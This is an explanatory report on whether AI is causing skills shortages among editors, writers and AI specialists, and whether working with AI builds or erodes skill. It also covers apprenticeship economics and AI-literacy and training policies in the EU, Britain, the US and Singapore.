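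In a 2026 paper cited by Wang and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workplaces that adopted AI had reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, but that workers' earnings and hours had not measurably changed. Jobs can therefore change a good deal before pay or employment figures do.

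## Whether there is a skills shortage, and in which skills

British publishers report that editors are among the hardest staff to recruit, while freelance writers and editors on Upwork are losing contracts. Both can be true, because a vacancy can stay open for reasons other than a lack of skilled people. Training therefore solves only some of the problems that employers call a skills shortage.

| Problem | What happens | What would help |
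|---|---|---|
| Skills shortage | Too few people have the skill, even at the going rate of pay | Training more people, and higher pay |
| Skills gap | Existing staff can't do part of their job | Training those staff |
| Pay set too low | Suitable people exist but work elsewhere | A better offer |
| Poor conditions | Suitable people don't apply, or soon leave | Better hours, security or prospects |

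A skills shortage can turn into a skills gap. For example, a publisher that can't hire an experienced editor may fill the vacancy by promoting a junior editor who isn't ready.

### How economists test for a shortage

In the 1950s American employers complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron called this a shortage only where vacancies stayed open at the pay that others already received for the same work. Higher pay should end such a shortage, because it attracts more people and leads employers to manage with fewer. But employers are slow to raise pay, partly because existing staff will want the same. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the shortage can last for years.

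Suppose, with invented figures, that publishers want 100 more editors every year at current pay. Each extra £1,000 of salary closes 80 vacancies, and salaries rise by £5 a year for every open vacancy. Salaries then have to rise by £1,250 a year to keep up with demand. They rise that fast only when 250 vacancies are open, so the shortage settles at that level. It halves if employers raise salaries twice as fast for each open vacancy, and it gradually disappears once demand stops growing.

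A real shortage should therefore leave some traces:

- Pay rises faster than in comparable occupations.
- Vacancies take longer to fill.
- Employers train people themselves or relax their requirements.

None of these is conclusive alone. For example, vacancies also last longer when employers become choosier. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012) that employers often cause the problem they complain about. He says they look for someone who has already done the same job, offer too little pay and don't want to train anybody.

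#### A vacancy below the going rate

A hypothetical publisher in Bristol offers £31,000 for an editor with five years' experience, when other local employers pay about £38,000. Twelve people apply in four months, and none has enough experience. If asked why the post is still empty, the publisher can truthfully answer that the applicants lack the skills. Ten suitable editors live nearby, but nine already earn £38,000 and the tenth has moved into corporate communications. When the publisher raises its offer to £39,000, three of the ten apply.

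The new editor probably comes from another publisher, which then has a vacancy. If that publisher can fill it at £38,000, perhaps by tempting the tenth editor back, the only problem was low pay. But if each publisher has to outbid the last, there is a real shortage.

The Bristol publisher may also find that an editor's work is worth only £35,000 to it. In that case it can't afford the going rate, and training more editors would help it only by lowering that rate.

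### What British employers report

The most detailed recent evidence on creative work is in *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (Carey, Giles and Hay, 2026), from Creative PEC, a research centre led by Newcastle University, and the consultancy Work Advance. It draws on a telephone survey of 1,302 employers with at least two staff, and on discussions with employers, freelancers and trade bodies. The British definition of the creative industries includes software, advertising and architecture as well as publishing.

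The government and an industry council paid for the audits so that the industries could "speak with a united voice" on skills. Employers' interest in publicly funded training may therefore have influenced their answers.

About 65 per cent of the employers had recruited in the previous two years, and 32 per cent of those, or 21 per cent of all employers, had found a vacancy hard to fill. Roughly four-fifths of this group blamed a lack of skills, experience or qualifications, so about one employer in six had met a skills shortage in that period.

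Official figures are much lower. DCMS, the British culture ministry, found that 3.2 per cent of creative businesses had a vacancy in 2024 that was hard to fill because applicants lacked skills, qualifications or experience, compared with 6.3 per cent of businesses across all sectors. The audits give a higher figure partly because they cover two years and include freelance hiring. The official figure may also be low because most creative firms are tiny and seldom have any vacancy at all. Even so, these statistics don't show that creative firms face shortages more often than other employers.

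In the audits, Carey and colleagues found that 32 per cent of employers had a skills gap, but they counted any employer who considered even one member of staff less than fully proficient, so a single new trainee is enough. The most common explanation, given by 39 per cent of employers with gaps, was that staff were new to their role.

#### Experienced staff and beginners

Carey and colleagues conclude that shortages are most acute among mid-career workers. Of the employers with shortages, 42 per cent were looking for people with five to ten years' experience, 30 per cent for people with two to five, and 23 per cent for entrants with less than two. The problem was clearest in advertising, screen, video games and design. People in the discussions attributed the mid-career shortage to AI reducing demand for juniors and increasing competition for mid-level staff, and to employers having promoted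 people quickly without training them.

In publishing, by contrast, 46 per cent of employers with shortages wanted entrants and only about 11 per cent wanted people with five to ten years' experience, according to the publishing volume of Creative PEC's *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (2026). Only 20 publishing employers answered the question, so these percentages represent roughly nine and two employers respectively. These numbers are too small to establish where publishing's shortages lie, but they don't support applying the 42 per cent figure to book or magazine editors.

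#### Whether "editing" means text or film

Newcastle University's *Watershed moment for the Creative industries* (2026), the press release for the audits, lists "editing" among the scarce skills, between data analysis and filming. The main report lists it under the screen industries, with filming and drone operation, so it almost certainly means cutting film and video rather than copy-editing. Among screen employers with hard-to-fill vacancies, 17 per cent named broadcasting and entertainment editors.

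Publishing employers also reported a lack of text editing skills, which the audits group with writing, copywriting and journalism. Of the 25 publishing employers with hard-to-fill vacancies, 23 per cent named newspaper, periodical and broadcast editors, 15 per cent translators and 12 per cent literary editors. The evidence that text editors are scarce therefore comes from about nine employers at most. Advertising firms also reported a lack of copywriting skills.

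#### Surveys by recruitment companies

Recruitment companies publish larger surveys with less detail. ManpowerGroup, for example, regularly asks employers in many countries how difficult it is to fill vacancies. The Bristol publisher would answer "very difficult" before it raised its offer, and so would an employer facing a real shortage. Such a survey can show whether hiring feels harder than it did a year ago, but not whether skills, pay or conditions are the cause. ManpowerGroup also sells recruitment and training services, so it benefits if employers believe skilled people are scarce.

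### AI specialists and people who use AI well

A company that wants someone to build an AI model and a magazine that wants an editor who can check AI drafts may both report a shortage of AI skills, even though they need people with different skills.

The British government commissioned the consultancy Gardiner & Theobald to survey organisations that develop or buy AI. According to the resulting *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), the share of employers that found at least one AI vacancy hard to fill fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent in 2025. The share that gave a lack of technical skills as a reason fell from 65 to 30 per cent.

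The consultancy still describes a "critical skills gap", and 97 per cent of respondents identified at least one skills gap in the market. The fall in hard-to-fill vacancies is more informative, because almost everyone can name a skill they would like more people to have. But only 119 of the 3,940 organisations contacted replied, and the 35 per cent figure is based on 66 of them, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The organisations that replied in 2025 may also differ from those that replied in 2020.

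The remaining difficulties were mostly in specialist and senior posts. Of the hard-to-fill vacancies, 44 per cent were for AI professionals and 42 per cent for AI leaders. Only 14 per cent were for people who don't mainly work on AI but whose jobs it may affect, such as editors or analysts who use AI. Two-thirds of the respondents develop AI products for sale, so they are not typical employers of editors.

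The creative audits come closer to the question but don't answer it, because Carey and colleagues designed the survey before generative AI had spread so widely and did not ask directly about its effects. Employers who expected to grow often mentioned AI unprompted when asked which computing skills their staff would need. They were talking about training existing staff, so this is mainly a skills gap rather than a shortage.

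In publishing, more basic skills were a bigger concern. Among employers with skills gaps, 43 per cent said staff needed to improve their Microsoft Office skills, and 26 per cent mentioned specialist software or hardware.

#### Whether AI skills raise pay

If people who use AI well are scarce, we would expect employers to pay more for them. PwC's 2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer reported that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56 per cent more than similar jobs that did not. But this gap may arise because people who already earn more acquire these skills first.

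Suppose a company has 40 senior editors earning £60,000 and 60 junior editors earning £35,000, and it pays nothing extra for AI skills. Half of the senior editors and a tenth of the juniors learn to use AI. The 26 editors with AI skills then earn about £54,200 on average, and the other 74 earn about £41,800. The apparent premium for AI skills is 30 per cent, but it comes entirely from seniority.

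Comparing more similar jobs reduces the problem. In *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (2021), Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues studied American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. Advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 11 per cent more pay than others from the same firm, and 5 per cent more than others with the same job title, but they mostly sought technical specialists. For freelancers who use generative AI, the best comparison is from Upwork, where Chin and colleagues found an hourly pay premium of about 1.5 per cent.

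A better test would follow the same people before and after they learned to use AI, and compare them with similar colleagues who had not yet learned. On present evidence, AI literacy adds little to a writer's or editor's hourly pay, which suggests that employers can fairly easily find people who have it.

### How Britain can forecast growth while freelancers lack work

The British government's *Creative Industries Job Plan* (DCMS, December 2026) cites a forecast by Skills England, the government's skills agency, that the creative industries will need 433,000 more workers between 2025 and 2035. Skills England's assessment in June put the increase at 416,000 in 30 priority occupations.

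Both figures are for extra jobs, and there would be a shortage only if too few graduates, career changers and immigrants took them. The industries employ 2.46 million people, so 433,000 more would mean growth of about 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 2.9 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024.

#### What the forecast assumes

Skills England's *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* (2026) explains how DCMS made the June projection. The ministry estimated how the industries' output had grown with investment, and assumed that annual investment would rise from £17 billion to the government's target of £31 billion by 2035. It then calculated how many workers the resulting output would require. The forecast therefore partly reflects a political ambition. The only alternative scenario assumes even more investment and gives 813,000 extra workers, so neither scenario covers investment falling short of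 the target.

Skills England did not adjust for AI because it considers the evidence too weak, but it accepts that the figures for exposed occupations may be too high. The June forecast implies that the priority occupations will grow from about 1.54 million people to 1.96 million. If AI made each worker 10 per cent more productive than the forecast assumes, 1.78 million people could produce the same output, and the increase would shrink from 416,000 to about 238,000. A 27 per cent gain would eliminate the increase, unless cheaper work led customers to buy more.

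#### Different jobs, seniority and places

Even if the forecast is right, many of the jobs will not suit a freelance writer. About a fifth of them (82,700 of 416,000) are for programmers and software developers. Software and IT services accounted for two-thirds of the growth in creative jobs between 2014 and 2024, while publishing lost about 27,000 jobs. Skills England itself reports fewer freelance writing and image jobs.

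Film and television can have a shortage of some workers and a surplus of others. Considine (2026), in *ScreenSkills, 4Skills report*, gives a headline figure of 50 per cent unemployment for the behind-the-scenes workforce. Because contracts in the industry are short, that figure depends heavily on how researchers count people who are between jobs or work only part of the time. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a general lack of workers. Yet a quarter of the screen employers who had recruited told Carey and colleagues that they had found a vacancy hard to fill. A production company may be unable to find an experienced producer while hundreds of junior crew members have no work.

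Location and contacts add to the mismatch. Creative industries provide 10.7 per cent of jobs in London but only 2.5 per cent in the North East of England, according to Skills England. Nearly half of the creative employers that had recruited used word of mouth. A freelancer in Newcastle may never hear about a suitable job in London, or may not be able to afford to move there.

### Which groups are scarce

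There is no general shortage of junior writers. Employment of young workers has fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI, and clients post fewer content-writing jobs on Upwork. Britain has plenty of people who might want this work. About 30,800 people completed degree-level or higher courses in English or in media, journalism and communications there in 2023–24, according to Skills England.

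The shortage of entrants reported in the publishing audit needs another explanation. Half of the publishing employers with hard-to-fill vacancies said applicants lacked work experience, which beginners can get only if someone hires them. A quarter said their pay or conditions were poor, compared with 14 per cent of creative employers generally.

The evidence on training is mixed. About a quarter of publishers with shortages or gaps took on less qualified people and trained them, as employers would in a real shortage. But only 4 per cent expanded traineeships or apprenticeships, compared with 15 per cent across the creative industries. Some publishers seem to be complaining that they can't find beginners who need no training, which is the kind of complaint Cappelli describes.

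For experienced editors, the evidence for and against a shortage is weaker, but a general shortage is unlikely. The audits don't record what the unfilled posts paid, so they don't show whether employers were offering the going rate. Among the 46 publishing employers with shortages or gaps, 28 per cent said these were pushing up wages, more than twice the share across the creative industries. That is the best evidence for a shortage, although it covers sales and finance staff as well as editors. Only 13 per cent had raised salaries in response.

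Demand is also growing too slowly to sustain the kind of shortage that Arrow and Capron described. Only 15 per cent of publishing employers expect to have more staff in three to five years, and 78 per cent expect no change. On Upwork, freelancers with strong profiles have lost some of their advantage, which would be surprising if clients were competing for experienced editors. Some specialists may still be scarce. Creative PEC cites earlier research which found that bilingual Welsh–English editors and scientific editors with knowledge of AI were hard to find.

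The case for a shortage is strongest for senior AI specialists. Of the 64 organisations that answered Gardiner & Theobald's question, 24 cited competition from other employers as a reason for hiring difficulties, and several said in interviews that they had lost staff to better offers. However, only a quarter of employers mentioned salary demands, the same share as in 2020. No employer cited its own failure to offer training as a reason.

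Employers have nevertheless widened their search, as they would in a real shortage. Of the organisations surveyed, 74 per cent had filled AI roles with people who had not used AI in their previous job, and 38 per cent of those that answered a question about foreign recruitment had hired from abroad. The share that took on apprentices for AI roles rose from 3 to 19 per cent in five years, though apprentices still made up only 3 per cent of AI staff. This probably helped ease the shortage of less senior specialists, but it does less to fill posts such as head of data architecture, which require years of practice with several technologies.

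## Whether working with AI builds or wears away skill

Senior posts are hard to fill partly because they take years of practice, so future shortages depend on whether people who work with AI still get that practice. "Deskilling" can refer to several different losses:

- Practised workers lose a skill that they stop using. A copy editor who has left grammar to AI for five years may miss errors she would once have caught.
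- Beginners never acquire the skill, because AI does the work on which they would have learned it.
- Jobs cease to require the skill, so people who still have it can no longer earn a living from it.

To show that practised editors lose skill, researchers would have to test the same editors' unaided work before and after years of using AI. For beginners, they can compare those who learned with AI and those who learned without it. Job advertisements and pay show whether employers still want a skill, but not whether anyone still has it. Records of AI use answer none of these questions, as Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, because they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do alone.

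Losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Few young copy editors could mark up a page for a typesetter, but publishers no longer need that skill. AI does, however, increase the need for people who can find false statements in fluent text.

### What writers report about their own skills

For *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 people who write for a living, from poets to technical writers. Participants rated how much they saw AI as a rival and, separately, as a collaborator. They also answered 21 questions about whether they put more or less effort into developing particular skills than before they used AI. The table shows how much higher people scored, on seven-point scales, for each additional point of rivalry or collaboration.

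| Outcome | Seeing AI as a rival | Seeing AI as a collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of skills overall | +0.23 | No clear link |
| Upkeep of writing skills | +0.24 | No clear link |
| Upkeep of cognitive skills | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Productivity | No clear link | +0.16 |
| Job satisfaction | No clear link | +0.12 |

Writers in the study who saw AI as a collaborator reported maintaining their skills about as much as other writers did, and their cognitive skills slightly more. They lacked only the extra effort that went with seeing AI as a rival. These results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that collaboration leads to skill deterioration.

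The largest group, 146 writers, scored high on both rivalry and collaboration. It was the only group that reported clearly more skill upkeep overall than writers who scored low on both, by about half a point. Writers who saw AI only as a collaborator reported the highest productivity. The group sizes are weak evidence of how common each view is among writers in general, because Varanasi and colleagues deliberately recruited people with strong views for and against AI.

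In the written comments, several people said they had handed proofreading and summarising over to AI, and one technical writer had stopped memorising style guides. Others had given up on skills they had only half developed, because AI could make up for what they lacked. An editor of search-engine text used ChatGPT for some tasks "so that I don't have to figure out how to do it myself." Experienced workers can therefore fail to learn new skills too.

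#### Why the survey cannot show cause

Seeing AI as a rival may make writers practise more, but caring about their craft may also make writers both practise more and resent AI. Suppose 100 ambitious writers rate how well they maintain their skills at 5 and 100 less ambitious writers rate it at 4, whatever they think of AI. If 70 of the ambitious writers and 30 of the others see AI as a rival, that group averages 4.7 and everyone else averages 4.3. The survey would then show a gap of 0.4 even though attitudes to AI had no effect. Employers' policies could produce a similar pattern, since some workplaces encouraged AI and others discouraged it.

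The answers also measure effort, not skill. Varanasi and colleagues chose to ask about effort because people often don't notice that a skill is fading, and work done with AI can feel like practice. They cite research on skill decay among pilots, first responders, and doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. That research makes a similar loss among writers plausible, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether it has happened.

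### Experiments that take the AI away

Most experiments on this question involve people learning something new, so they are evidence about beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

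The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. If scores followed a bell curve, about 77 per cent of those who worked alone did better than the average person in the AI group. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise AI. People without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to solve them.

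Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
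| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measures what people had understood, not what they would remember a month later.

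#### Practice with AI that improved writing

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found the opposite effect with cover letters. In their first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some practised by rewriting a letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

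People who practised with AI typed far less during practice but wrote better letters in the test. Their average score was higher than the scores of about 65 per cent of those who practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later. In a second experiment, practising with AI raised scores more than personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience.

The scoring favoured the AI tool because GPT-4o rated how well each letter followed the same five principles the tool applied. The differences were smaller when people judged which of two letters deserved an interview. In the first experiment, letters from the AI group won 54 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for people who had practised alone. In the second, AI practice and editors' feedback tied at 51 per cent. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, since it lasted about four minutes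 and by the next day people who had done it were no better than those who hadn't practised.

A third experiment showed that the benefit came from seeing a good example. People who only read a letter that AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with the tool.

#### What separates the gains from the losses

Whether AI builds or wears away skill seems to depend partly on how much of the thinking the learner does. In Bastani and colleagues' trial with about a thousand school pupils, which Fan reviews, a standard GPT-4 tutor raised marks in maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered marks in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice marks by 127 per cent and caused no detectable loss in the exam. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, also found harm mainly among those who asked for solutions. Contractor and Reyes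 found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, but people who had used it to generate text lost their gains without it.

Fan warns against treating this explanation as proven. Experimenters randomly assigned which tool each person received, but could not assign how much thinking each person did with it. Fan also concludes that the trials are too small and too specific to show whether AI is eroding skill across the population.

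The other difference is how much someone can learn from a finished answer. Lira and colleagues suggest that one good letter shows what clear writing looks like, whereas the answer to a maths or programming problem often doesn't show how someone reached it. Editing probably includes both kinds of task. A junior editor can compare a clumsy paragraph with AI's tighter version and see what changed. But a corrected date doesn't show why an experienced editor doubted the original or where she looked it up.

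Even for writing, one good example may not be enough to build skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and emails, but they did no better on later tasks they did alone. Lira and colleagues' participants used AI only once, just after a lesson on what to look for. A beginner who generates articles every day under deadline has less reason to study what the AI writes.

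Script writers who tried a storytelling tool for *Fabula* (2026) worried about how such tools might affect writers' skills. One said of certain writing skills that "you only get better by doing it", and another was glad not to have had such tools as a child. A few objected to hiding features from students to make them work harder, and thought students should decide for themselves.

### Freelancers who correct instead of writing

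Employees may get training from their employer, but freelancers learn mostly on paid jobs. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this makes them lose skill and market value together:

- Clients use AI for routine drafts and hire freelancers to correct them, for less than they used to pay for original work.
- Freelancers spend their hours removing AI's errors, so they get less practice at writing. With less income, they learn whatever will bring in work this month instead of developing over years.
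- As AI improves, it takes over the correcting too. The freelancer then has neither kept the old craft nor built a new one.

The evidence is stronger for the loss of market value than for the loss of skill. Rajpal draws on platform studies by Hui and colleagues and by Demirci and colleagues, and on the lower rates agencies pay for correcting machine translation. Kim and colleagues, whom Rajpal also cites, found that people pay less for work done with AI even when the quality is the same. The account of clients hiring freelancers to repair AI drafts comes partly from Rajpal's own unpublished interviews.

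None of this measures what freelancers can do. Siddiq and Zhang find that strong profiles count for less on Upwork, but the same result would appear if freelancers had kept all their skill and clients had stopped paying for it. Rajpal says that catching fluent errors takes real skill, yet expects years of doing it to leave people with little worth defending. A translator who checks every sentence against the original still practises part of the craft, and much more of it than one who has time only to fix awkward phrases. How far correction wears away skill may therefore depend on how much time the client pays for.

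Researchers could test whether correcting AI drafts wears away writing skill by asking freelancers for a piece of unaided work every year and comparing those who moved into correcting with those who kept writing. Without such a test, the loss of skill remains a reasonable prediction.

### How beginners pay for their training

Training is expensive for employers and the trainee may leave, a problem economists associate with Gary Becker. *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, explains how law firms pay for training through the simple work trainees do. The firms bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and the associate accepts lower pay in return for learning.

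A publisher might have a similar arrangement. In this invented example, a trainee editor costs £30,000 a year in salary and £8,000 in senior editors' time.

| | Simple work | Harder work | Total value | Publisher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £24,000 | £16,000 | £40,000 | +£2,000 |
| AI does the simple work | £0 | £26,000 | £26,000 | −£12,000 |
| AI also makes the harder work 50% more valuable | £0 | £39,000 | £39,000 | +£1,000 |

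In the second row, the trainee uses the freed time for harder work but isn't yet good at it. The publisher would break even only if it cut the salary to £18,000, which few trainees could live on. In the last row, AI helps the trainee enough to make up for the lost work.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model two effects of AI on training. AI raises the floor, the level at which a trainee becomes more useful than AI alone, and it may also raise the ceiling, what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ratio of ceiling to floor is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

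#### Where the threshold comes from

The number comes from a simplified version of the model, in which trainees earn nothing until they finish. A trainee can leave at any time and earn what her present knowledge is worth, so the employer has to teach slowly enough to make staying to learn the rest worthwhile. If *G* is a trained editor's yearly output and *r* is the rate at which the trainee discounts future income, her output with *t* years of training left can be at most *G* × *e*^(−*rt*). Training that lasts *T* years is worth *G* × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) to the employer in today's money.

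That value is highest when *T* is 1/*r*, which is five years at a rate of 20 per cent. The trainee then starts at *G*/*e*, or 37 per cent of a trained editor's output. AI that can only do work below this level does not reduce the value. If AI can do more, the employer has to bring the trainee above AI's level immediately, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for the trainee's work. In the table, the trained editor's output is constant.

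| AI's output alone, as a share of a trained editor's | Ratio | Length of training | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.718 or more | 5 years | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 49% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 3 months | 13% |

A ratio below *e* doesn't have to end training. If AI alone can produce 80 per cent of what a trained editor used to, but also doubles what the editor can produce, the ratio is 2.5. Training is still about twice as profitable as it was before AI. Training is most at risk where AI replaces beginners and does little for experts.

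#### Who trains the beginners

Training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models beginners who learn tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down, from the expert they work beside. Everyone wants to work with the best experts, but beginners have no savings, can't borrow against future skill and can't accept a wage below zero, so they can offer a good mentor only their labour.

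If AI does part of that labour, the best experts take on fewer beginners. The other beginners train under weaker experts, learn less and later pass on less. Output rises when firms adopt the AI, but growth can then slow for generations.

AI can also increase the number of training places. Suppose a leading editor runs one list of books with four assistants, and AI halves the number each list needs. If AI also reduces supervision enough for her to run three lists, she trains six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence fits a loss of places better, but direct evidence on who now trains whom is scarce. The fall in junior hiring is consistent with both models, although it has other possible causes.

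### Replies to the apprenticeship problem

AI could make training cheaper by doing some of the teaching. If it halved the time senior editors spend on training in the example above, the publisher's loss would shrink from £12,000 to £8,000 a year. The cover-letter experiments suggest that AI can teach some writing skills as well as an editor's feedback does. It is less likely to replace sitting beside someone who knows why a particular source is unreliable, which is the kind of knowledge Ide means.

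Beginners might also reach difficult work sooner. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Abraham Kim, 2026), an article on Garicano and Rayo's research, describes junior lawyers who skip the menial tasks and bill more from the start. But they also finish training sooner, which gives the firm less time to profit from them. Whether beginners learn less depends on what the menial tasks would have taught them. Fetching coffee teaches a trainee nothing about editing, but proofreading hundreds of manuscripts may teach an editor to recognize normal prose, and so to notice what to question.

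Trainees could instead pay for training afterwards. The editor in the example would have to repay £24,000 for two years of training, perhaps by accepting £6,000 a year less for four years. This works only if she stays or the contract still binds her after she leaves, and she bears the risk that AI will make the skill less valuable before she has finished repaying. Abraham Kim also mentions public grants and loans, which move some of that risk to taxpayers. Another option he mentions is better university teaching, so that graduates start out more skilled than AI. Rayo favours teaching broad principles that help people direct AI and judge its output, but a university would still have to teach the judgement that trainees used to learn on the job at publishers.

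## Training and readiness policies

Better university teaching would come too late for people who already work as writers, editors or analysts. Governments, unions and researchers have proposed other measures for them. Supporters of training programmes assume that people can't use AI or lack the skills for a particular job. Supporters of union rules assume that workers have too little say in how employers use AI, and supporters of job-creation programmes assume that there won't be enough work even for well-trained people.

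The table shows the main policies as of December 2026.

| Policy | Who pays | Who qualifies | Whether it is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to support AI literacy | Employers | People who use AI on the employer's behalf | Yes, but weaker since July 2026 |
| US framework for AI literacy | Existing federal training funds | Whoever a local programme accepts | No |
| Britain's AI Skills Boost | Government and partner companies | Every adult | No |
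| Workforce Pell Grants (US) | Federal government | People with low incomes on approved short courses | Yes, for the government |
| SkillsFuture Credit (Singapore) | Government | Citizens aged 25 and over | Yes, for the government |
| Creative Industries Job Plan (Britain) | Government and companies | Mainly young people and creative businesses | No |
| Writers Guild of America contract of 2023 | Film and television studios | Writers working under the contract | Yes, for studios that signed, until May 2026 |
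| Gene Sperling's full-employment programme | Government, from AI's economic gains | People who need work | No, it is a proposal |

### AI literacy for everyone

The European Union is the only jurisdiction that makes AI literacy a legal duty for employers in general, according to Interface's 2026 policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act places this duty on companies that develop AI systems and on "deployers", who use them professionally, so it covers a publisher whose editors use ChatGPT.

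From February 2025, these organisations had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. That November, the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty but made it easier to meet. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the new wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, cites the burden on smaller companies.

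National authorities have been able to enforce the duty since 2 August. Under the Commission's guidance, as summarised by Clemens (2026) in *EU AI Act Article 4*, employers need no certificates and can keep their own record of training. In one example from the guidance, a company's staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should know about risks such as invented facts. A publisher could probably comply by giving its editors a short talk on such errors and noting who attended.

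Clemens, who runs a website for freelancers, argues that the duty applies to freelancers too, because anyone who uses AI professionally is a deployer. But deployers have to support "their staff and other persons" who use AI on their behalf, so it is unclear what a freelancer without staff has to do. A publisher has to support freelancers who use its AI system on its behalf, as well as its employees. In practice, it may instead ask these freelancers to prove that they already have the skills, and leave them to pay for any training.

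Interface suggests three levels of training. Everyone would learn the basic risks, people whose jobs require AI would learn to check its output, and those who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have to pass an assessment. A copy editor who corrects AI drafts would be at the middle level. Interface also recommends testing what people have learned, because an attendance record shows only that a course took place. Most existing tests are designed for students or the general public, so Interface advises against certificates until there are better tests.

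#### Free courses in Britain

The British government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, up from its original target of 7.5 million, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer*. The new target is equivalent to roughly three in ten British jobs. People who complete the government's AI courses already receive a digital badge. Smith (2026) argues in *AI Skills Boost*, an article for Skills England, that a lack of digital and AI skills is keeping Britain from adding £400 billion to its economy by 2030.

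The courses take between 20 minutes and a day and cover everyday tasks such as drafting text, according to Enterprise Nation, which supports small businesses. At least two million of the 10 million people are meant to come from small and medium-sized firms. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body and one of the partners, says the programme covers only the basics in 2026.

Courses like these could reduce the work available to writers. For example, a small hotel chain might pay a freelancer for 20 newsletter articles a year. If a receptionist learns in a free course to draft the newsletter with AI, the freelancer loses that client. Basic AI skills may help the freelancer keep up with competitors, but they don't create demand for text, and they will probably add even less to pay once 10 million people have them.

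#### Guidance in the United States

The US Department of Labor's approach is voluntary. *The U.S. Department of Labor’s Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* (Mack and Stockton, 2026) encourages state agencies, job centres and colleges to offer more AI training, and refers them to earlier advice on using existing federal workforce funds for it. Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists the framework's five subjects: how AI works, what it can be used for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly.

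Of the subjects taught in AI literacy training, evaluating output is the closest to an editor's work, but a short course can't replace the years of practice behind editorial judgement. Such training addresses the wrong skill if employers mainly lack people with that judgement.

### Skills for particular jobs

Writers who want to change occupation need longer training. In July 2025, a US budget law extended Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students, to courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. These Workforce Pell Grants became available on 1 July 2026. They are open to people with a bachelor's degree, as many writers and editors have, but not to people with a graduate degree. An editor on the US median salary of $77,920 would probably earn too much to qualify, but one who had lost her job might be eligible.

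A course has to meet several conditions:

- The state's governor must approve it as preparation for work that is in demand, highly skilled or well paid.
- At least 70 per cent of students must finish, and at least 70 per cent of those who finish must find a job.
- Tuition can't exceed the amount by which former students' median earnings are above 150 per cent of the poverty line for a single person.

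A course could pass the second test even if only 49 of every 100 people who started it found a job. Under the third, a course whose former students typically earn $34,000 can charge up to about $10,000, the difference between those earnings and 150 per cent of the poverty line (about $24,000). These rules favour training for occupations where employers are hiring, so a copywriting course would probably struggle to qualify while clients are commissioning less content.

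Singapore gives workers money for training and lets them choose their courses. Citizens receive S$500 of SkillsFuture Credit when they turn 25, and in 2024 those aged 40 and over received another S$4,000 for selected courses. Since 2025, this older group can also claim an allowance during full-time training, which replaces half of their previous earnings, up to S$3,000 a month, for a maximum of two years.

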